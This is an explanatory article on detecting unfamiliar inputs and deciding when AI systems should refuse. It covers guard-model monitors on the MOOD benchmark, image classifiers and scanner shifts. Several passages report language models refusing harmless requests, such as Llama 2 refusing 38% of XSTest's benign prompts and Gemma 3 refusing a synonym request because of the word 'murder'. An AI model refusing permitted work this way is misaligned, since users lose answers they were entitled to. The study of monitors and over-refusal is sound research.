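The MOOD benchmark includes harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, then added novelty detectors. They tested the combinations on seven kinds of unsafe conversation absent from the guard's training data. They also machine-translated 500 ordinary harmless conversations into Swahili, which changes the language and very little else. Each threshold flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

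| Monitor | New kinds of unsafe conversation caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The gain is useful but modest. In a second family of models, a small guard with novelty detection matched or beat a guard 20 times larger without it. However, the false alarms fall disproportionately on one group of users. If 200 of 10,000 harmless conversations were in Swahili, the guard with the Mahalanobis distance would flag about 197 of them and 98 of the other 9,800, so 2% of the conversations would produce two thirds of the false alarms. Perplexity provided more than half of the gain in detection with much smaller drawbacks.

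Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data removed most of the problem without reducing detection. Developers can only do this for styles they have noticed, and another unfamiliar language could cause the same problem. The guard model's own rate of 0% is also hard to interpret, because a guard that could not read Swahili might flag nothing, and MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations to test this.

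A fair test needs both harmful and harmless text in each style. *SITO* (2026) reports such a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service caught harmful text in Ukrainian and Surzhyk at least as often as in English, and it flagged only 0.8% of the harmless cases translated from English into Ukrainian. A change of language therefore need not cause false alarms, at least when a filter looks for harm in languages it handles well.

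### Why the line is harder to draw in text

A sketch may be entirely new to an image classifier trained on photographs, but few styles of text are entirely new to a large language model, because its training data already includes slang, legal prose, computer code and many languages. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test sets are not new relative to this pretraining. They argue that guard models learn what counts as safe mostly from later, narrower training, so they measure novelty against that. The Swahili conversations were unfamiliar only relative to this smaller set, and a different reference set would change which conversations count as unfamiliar.

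A general assistant also has no list of known classes. The airline's system could not answer the voucher request because none of its labels fitted, but an assistant can respond to requests that nobody has made before. A request for a lullaby about a retired lighthouse may be new, but it is harmless and the assistant can probably fulfil it. A harmful request, such as one for help with a common crime, may be thoroughly familiar. T3's formal set-up puts adversarial prompts, toxic text and off-topic questions into one "harmful" distribution, so it equates novelty with harm from the start.

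Style and meaning are also harder to separate when the same words carry both. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a computer program, and replacing two words makes it a question about murder. Arora and colleagues concede that their division of a text into semantic and background features is a simplification. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes how filters may flag ordinary speech that resembles abuse on the surface, such as dialect grammar, friendly banter or slurs that a group has reclaimed. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also give speakers of the dialect less protection from real abuse. The best evidence of these false alarms comes from varieties of English.

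### Refusals that safety training teaches

Language models with no novelty detector also refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, which Meta released that year, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. Without the safety instructions that Meta supplied with the model, these figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright, and most of these were questions about the private details of fictional characters.

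Novelty probably doesn't explain these refusals, because most of the prompts are short questions in everyday English. Röttger and colleagues suggest that words such as "killing" appeared mainly in dangerous requests during safety training, so the models learned to refuse requests containing them. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested a broader version of the explanation. They took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about opening it legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 to refuse the original requests while still answering ordinary ones. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before this training and 71% afterwards. When they reworded the harmless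 versions to be less and less like the originals, the refusal rate fell to 45%.

The trained model refused less as a request moved away from harmful examples, whereas a novelty detector refuses more as a request moves away from acceptable ones. The two causes of refusal also need different remedies. Adding Swahili conversations to MOOD's reference data made an unfamiliar language familiar, but correcting a learned refusal requires examples in which requests with the alarming or incidental wording are answered.

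Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless training examples with 248 that they built from the harmful requests. Refusals of requests involving SQL, a database language, fell from 99% to 5%. Words such as "drop" and "inject" are ordinary in SQL but sound alarming elsewhere. Refusals of school maths problems also fell, from 96% to 1%, and alarming words can hardly have caused those. The earlier training had apparently made the model refuse almost by default. With the new examples, however, the model answered more harmful requests, up from 1.4% to 8% on one benchmark. It still refused 59% of the hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench.

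The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model answers harmless prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each example refusal into a stock apology and an explanation of the danger. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on both parts, and 71% after training on the explanations alone. It still complied with only 2% of one set of harmful requests, but its compliance with another set rose from 2% to 6%. A stock apology is the same for every harmful request, so training on it does little to teach the model what made a particular request dangerous. In a related experiment, explanations that named the specific act raised the share of harmless prompts answered to 80%.

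Some recent filters make far fewer of these mistakes. The one in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flags 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The service tested in *SITO* flagged 1.3% of the harmless English texts that its testers had written to look harmful, although it missed about one harmful text in nine. Some models still make these mistakes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a user who wants synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 answered, but Gemma 3, a newer model from Google, refused because of the word "murder".

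## Refusing on novelty or on expected error

When a system refuses an input it would have handled correctly, the user loses an answer and no mistake is prevented. Researchers disagree about how to avoid this. Those who build full-spectrum benchmarks argue that a blurred dog is still a dog, so a system should classify dogs however they look and refuse only new classes. Researchers in failure detection argue that a system should refuse any input its model would get wrong, including the blurred dog if the model would classify it as a car.

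Both groups would refuse an image of a wolf if the classifier had not been trained on wolves. They differ only over images of known classes. A full-spectrum benchmark counts every refusal of such an image as a false alarm, while a failure-detection benchmark counts the refusal as a success if the classifier mislabelled the image.

### The case for each rule

Averly and Chao (2023) argue in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that the full-spectrum rule makes sense only if the classifier labels every restyled image correctly, and that flagging all restyled images makes sense only if it labels none correctly. They checked both assumptions on two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary ImageNet training and one from CLIP. The hardest of their four test sets, ImageNet-A, contains unedited photographs that its makers chose because a classifier mislabeled them. In the table, "accepted" means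 the share of images that MSP lets through when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary photographs.

| Known classes in | Ordinary network: correct | Ordinary network: accepted | CLIP network: correct | CLIP network: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| Artwork (ImageNet-R) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
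| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

Both assumptions were false, except for the ordinary network on ImageNet-A. The ordinary network labelled 24.1% of the sketches correctly while MSP accepted 65.7%, so the system would have given wrong answers for at least 41.6% of all the sketches. The CLIP network labelled sketches and artwork more accurately, and MSP also accepted more of them. Averly and Chao conclude that a robust model should label restyled images and a weak one should refuse them.

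A supporter of the full-spectrum rule can reply that the same blurred dog would then change from unfamiliar to familiar whenever an engineer retrained the classifier, and that refusing it might hide a weakness that better training could remove. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, point out that besides preventing mistakes, detecting new classes helps people collect examples of them and teach them to the system. A flag that covers both wolves and misclassified dogs would be less useful for this.

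Proponents of failure detection reply that people cannot agree on when an input starts to look unfamiliar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Choosing the step at which the images become unfamiliar would be arbitrary, but anyone with the correct labels can count the network's mistakes. Guérin and colleagues concede that the boundary is clearer for new classes.

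### Testing detectors on mistakes

Failure detection is hard to measure fairly because some detectors change how the classifier trains. A detector that makes the classifier worse may get a higher score because the added mistakes are easy to catch. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which also rewards the classifier's accuracy. AURC is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds.

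Suppose a classifier gets three of four images right, and its only mistake has the third-highest confidence. The error rate is 0 if the system accepts one or two images, 1/3 if it accepts three and 1/4 if it accepts all four, so AURC is about 15%. If the mistake had the lowest confidence, AURC would be about 6%. A classifier that made no mistakes would score 0 however it ranked the images.

Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors on six data sets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They tested the detectors on ordinary images, damaged images, new classes and unfamiliar varieties of known classes, such as a breed of ape missing from the training data. These are some of the AURC figures for CIFAR-100, where lower is better. Max-Logit uses the largest logit as the familiarity score, without applying softmax.

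| Test images | MSP, convolutional network | Max-Logit, convolutional network | MSP, transformer | Mahalanobis, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0% | 8.8% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar varieties | 23.0% | 23.3% | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Damaged | 28.9% | 31.2% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 31.2% | 31.8% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny-ImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 22.2% |

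MSP did better whenever the classes were known, while Max-Logit and the Mahalanobis distance did better on most of the new classes. Across all the data sets, no method consistently beat MSP or a variant that averages many runs of the network with random parts switched off.

A numerical problem may have made MSP look worse in other studies. Computers usually store probabilities with limited precision, so very high ones round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. When Jaeger and colleagues used higher precision for a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for detecting mistakes rose from 85.9% to 94.9%.

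Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a classifier's mistakes a perfect OOD detector would miss. They simulated such a detector in 54 scenarios, using two networks, three training sets and nine kinds of unfamiliar image for each training set. Three of the nine kinds contained new classes, three had a changed appearance and three were adversarial attacks. When the unfamiliar images contained new classes, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier also mislabelled some familiar images. That share would be larger in a test with a smaller proportion of new-class images. With changed appearance or adversarial attacks, the detector missed a larger share of mistakes and also refused many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

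They also found a small improvement that takes almost no extra work. Most detectors learn what is normal from all the training images, including the few that the classifier gets wrong. Leaving those out raised the share of mistakes that one detector caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its refusals that were justified.

### Why Max-Logit can lead on new classes and trail on mistakes

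Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on two tasks. The first was to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, and Max-Logit had an AUROC of 80.5% and MSP 79.8%. The second, failure detection, was to separate correctly classified photographs from both misclassified ones and new classes, and MSP had an AUROC of 86.9% and Max-Logit 84.1%. When artwork replaced the ordinary photographs, the gap in failure detection grew, with MSP at 76.1% and Max-Logit at 68.9%.

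A detector should flag the new classes in both tests, and this reversal comes instead from the ordinary photographs that the classifier mislabels. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the new classes almost identically, but Max-Logit ranked more of the mislabelled photographs as familiar. This improves its results when every ordinary photograph counts as familiar, but worsens them when the detector should also flag the classifier's mistakes.

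An invented example with the dog-and-car classifier shows how this can happen:

| Image | Logits | MSP | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, labelled "dog" | 12 and 2 | over 99.9% | 12 |
| Dog inside a car, wrongly labelled "car" | 14 and 14.1 | 52% | 14.1 |
| Wolf, labelled "dog" | 9 and 7 | 88% | 9 |

The dog inside the car has strong evidence for two labels, so it gets a high Max-Logit score but a low MSP score. In new-class detection, the wolf should score lower than both dogs. Max-Logit ranks the images this way, but MSP scores the dog inside the car below the wolf. In failure detection, the correctly labelled dog should score highest. It does under MSP, but Max-Logit scores the dog inside the car above it.

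The choice of threshold can also exaggerate the lead of newer detectors. Researchers usually set it to accept 95% of all ordinary photographs, including those the classifier mislabels. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95% of the correctly labelled photographs instead. Mislabelled photographs tend to have low familiarity scores, so leaving them out makes the threshold stricter, and every detector accepted fewer new-class images. MSP improved the most and roughly caught up with the newer detectors on a ResNet-50.

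Later work confirms MSP's lead on mistakes. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 19 existing detectors on images of known classes that were damaged or changed in style. On a vision transformer, MSP had a mean AUROC of 85.4% for finding mistakes, compared with 80.2% for Max-Logit, 77.4% for energy and 49.4% for nearest neighbours. Their own detector, CANARY, combines MSP with a second score that measures how typical an image is of the predicted class. This score ignores the main directions in which the training features vary, to avoid repeating information already in MSP. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 379 of 385 tests, but gained only 0.1 points on that transformer and 0.9 on a network where MSP was weaker. Shin and Kim did not test new classes.

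It is less certain that Max-Logit leads on new classes because it accepts misclassified images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and likewise found that those based on class probabilities were best at detecting mistakes. But when they compared new classes with correctly classified images only, energy and Max-Logit still did best on near-OOD images with convolutional networks. If accepting misclassified images were the whole explanation, Max-Logit's lead should have disappeared in this test. The new classes came from other image collections, so a difference in style may account for some of the remaining lead.

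The failure-detection results also include an exception, since Guérin and colleagues found that ReAct helped to catch mistakes when they combined it with MSP or energy. Yang and colleagues cite this study, yet they describe earlier studies as unanimous that no modern detector beats MSP at finding mistakes. Guérin and colleagues used small images and included adversarial attacks in their tests, which may explain the difference.

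### Chow's rule

None of these scores determines how often a system should refuse. That depends on the costs, and the standard principle is Chow's rule, which goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs cₑ and a refusal costs cᵣ. If the best label has probability p of being correct, answering costs (1 − p)cₑ on average, so the system should refuse when

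(1 − p)cₑ > cᵣ

If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, the system should refuse whenever p is below 90%. If an error is only twice as bad, the threshold drops to 50%.

The rule supports the failure-detection side because it depends on the chance of a mistake, not its cause. But it requires the true probability, and MSP is only an estimate, which can be high when a new class has features similar to those of a known one. Li and colleagues found that even with the largest DINOv2 network, MSP accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Confidence can also be badly wrong about known classes. The ordinary network mislabelled every image in ImageNet-A, yet MSP accepted 81.5% of them.

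The probability that an answer is correct has two parts:

p = P(known class) × P(label is correct, if the class is known)

Suppose the classifier is 97% sure that an image shows a dog rather than a car, but there is a 10% chance that it shows neither. Then p, the probability that the answer is correct, is 0.90 × 0.97, or about 87%, and a system that counts one error as ten refusals should refuse. A system using MSP alone would accept the image, because its score would be 97%. For the dog inside the car, the chance of a known class is nearly 100%, but the classifier is almost evenly split between the two labels, so a detector of new classes would accept an image that the system should refuse.

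So neither novelty nor confidence is enough on its own. Averly and Chao suggest combining MSP with another detector but did not test a combination. One obstacle is that novelty scores are not probabilities. Converting a score into the probability that an input belongs to a new class requires estimating how common new classes are, and a high score may only mean that a familiar object looks unusual. CANARY addresses a different problem, and Shin and Kim acknowledge that it cannot detect an image whose features are entirely typical of the wrong class.

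### A thousand inputs

Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs. It correctly labels 95% of the 800 ordinary inputs, 60% of the 150 restyled inputs, and none of the 50 inputs from new classes. Without refusals, it makes 40 + 60 + 50 = 150 errors.

A perfect detector of new meaning refuses the 50 new-class inputs and leaves 100 errors. Now consider a more typical novelty detector, which refuses 5% of the ordinary inputs, 60% of the restyled ones and 50% of the new classes, regardless of whether the model is right:

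| Inputs | Refused | Errors prevented | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Restyled | 90 | 36 | 24 |
| New classes | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 155 | 63 | 87 |

The novelty detector leaves 13 fewer errors than the perfect detector of new meaning, even though it misses half of the new classes. It also makes 105 more refusals, or about eight for each extra error it prevents. It is the better choice only if an error is more than about eight times as bad as a refusal.

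This trade is so poor because the detector refuses ordinary inputs and misses new classes. It refuses 20 ordinary inputs for each error those refusals prevent, and the new classes it misses add 25 errors that the perfect detector would have avoided. Refusing restyled inputs is more efficient, since 90 refusals prevent 36 errors, or one error for every 2.5 refusals.

The next table compares other policies, measuring total cost in refusals. The last two are idealised, since no real detector sorts inputs this well.

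| Policy | Refusals | Errors left | Cost if an error costs 2 | Cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse nothing | 0 | 150 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Refuse new classes only | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,050 |
| Typical novelty detector | 155 | 87 | 329 | 1,025 |
| Refuse all new and restyled inputs | 200 | 40 | 280 | 600 |
| Refuse exactly the mistakes | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

The full-spectrum policy of refusing only new classes is better than also refusing every restyled input if an error counts as much as two refusals, but worse if it counts as much as ten. The ranking changes at 2.5 refusals per error, where Chow's rule begins to favour refusing an input that has a 40% chance of error. A perfect failure detector would do best at either weighting while refusing slightly fewer inputs than the novelty detector.

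The example assumes that, within each group, the novelty detector refuses right and wrong answers equally often. Real detectors usually refuse wrong answers somewhat more often. If 54 of the 90 refused restyled inputs were mistakes, instead of 36, only 69 errors would remain, and the detector would be worthwhile if an error were more than about 3.4 times as bad as a refusal. This threshold also depends on the model's accuracy. If better training raised accuracy on restyled inputs from 60% to 90%, refusing one at random would be worthwhile only if an error were more than ten times as bad as a refusal.

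### Testing whether a shift does harm

After a hospital changes its scanner, its engineers need to know whether the model still works, and they may not have correct labels for the new images. An ordinary test for covariate shift would only confirm that the images have changed. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, define a shift as harmful if it may weaken the model's performance. Their test, the Detectron, builds on Rejectron's search for disagreement between rules that fit the training data. It examines a small batch of unlabelled inputs as follows:

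1. It trains a new classifier to match the training labels while disagreeing with the deployed model on as much of the batch as possible. For a batch of N inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than one training example.
2. It removes the inputs on which the two disagree and trains another classifier on the rest, up to five in all. It then records the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed with the model.
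3. It repeats these steps on 100 batches of ordinary data, to see how much disagreement arises without a shift.
4. It raises an alarm if the new batch produced more disagreement than 95% of the ordinary batches.

Suppose a digit classifier trained only on white digits receives black ones. A second classifier could give every black digit a different label from the first and still fit the training data, so the test would raise an alarm. If the training data had included random changes of colour, the second classifier could not easily change its answers on black digits without getting training examples wrong, so an alarm would be less likely. Whether a shift counts as harmful can therefore depend on how the model was trained.

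Ginsberg and colleagues also tried a version that measures the uncertainty of the classifiers' averaged predictions. The table shows how often this version detected three real shifts at a 5% false alarm rate. "Best other" is the highest detection rate among seven existing approaches.

| Shift | Detectron, 10 inputs | Best other, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Best other, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
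| Newly collected photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease records from other health systems | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

All three shifts lowered the models' accuracy, so the results show that the test finds harmful shifts quickly, but not whether it ignores harmless ones. The test measures whether the training data and method allow more than one answer, so it could raise an alarm even if a model trained on white digits happened to read black ones perfectly. It may also miss harm if the chosen type of model is poorly suited to the task. Even so, it is more closely tied to the model's predictions than a test that compares internal features. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, notes that such tests can respond to changes that may not affect the labels.

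The Detectron tests a whole batch, so it cannot show which scan to refuse. It is meant to help engineers decide when to withdraw a model and retrain it. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, the test quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with darker skin. The researchers warn that withholding a model from a population can leave those people with worse care, and that the test is no substitute for collecting more varied data.

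### Matching the response to the shift

Chow's rule can cover more choices than answering or refusing. The system compares the expected loss of each response and picks the one with the lowest. Suppose that in eye screening an error has a loss of 20 units, asking a specialist who is always right has a loss of 4, and retaking the photograph has a loss of 1. If the model has a 70% chance of being correct on a dim photograph, answering has an expected loss of 0.30 × 20 = 6. If a retake would raise that chance to 95%, retaking the photograph and then answering has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, which is lower than that of answering now or asking the specialist.

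If the eye has a disease that the model cannot name, a clearer photograph does not help. Retaking the photograph and then answering would cost 21, so the system should ask the specialist. The two photographs could have the same novelty score and still need different responses.

| Situation | Suitable response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The style is new, but tests show the model handles it | Answer | The tests may not cover every variation |
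| The model is somewhat less accurate, and the user can check the answer | Answer with a warning | People may ignore frequent warnings |
| The image is blurred, dark or badly framed | Recapture the input | It does not help if the subject is new |
| Every input has changed, as with a new scanner | Adapt the model, and have people check its answers meanwhile | It takes time and usually labelled examples |
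| The input belongs to a new class | Ask a person | Experts are expensive and may be slow |

The burden of each response also depends on the setting, and a change of procedure can reduce it, as it did for refusals in the Thai eye clinics. A warning is little trouble when a user can easily check a label against a photograph, but it offers little protection in an automated process that nobody monitors. Adapting a model to a new style doesn't change its list of labels, but a new class requires someone to decide on a new label.

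A single novelty score rarely shows whether an input reflects covariate shift or semantic shift. When Jaziri and colleagues compared several detectors on CIFAR-10, flipped and adversarially altered images tended to score closer to familiar images than butterflies and handwritten digits did, but the scores overlapped heavily.

Trying a simple response first can help show why an input was flagged. If a clinic retakes a flagged photograph in better light and the flag disappears, the lighting was probably the cause. If a sharp, well-lit photograph still gets a high score, a new disease or an unusual eye becomes more likely, and the extra cost of a specialist is easier to justify. Retaking flagged photographs doesn't catch a new disease that the system accepts with high confidence, because that photograph is never flagged. To find those errors, someone has to check a sample of the accepted cases.
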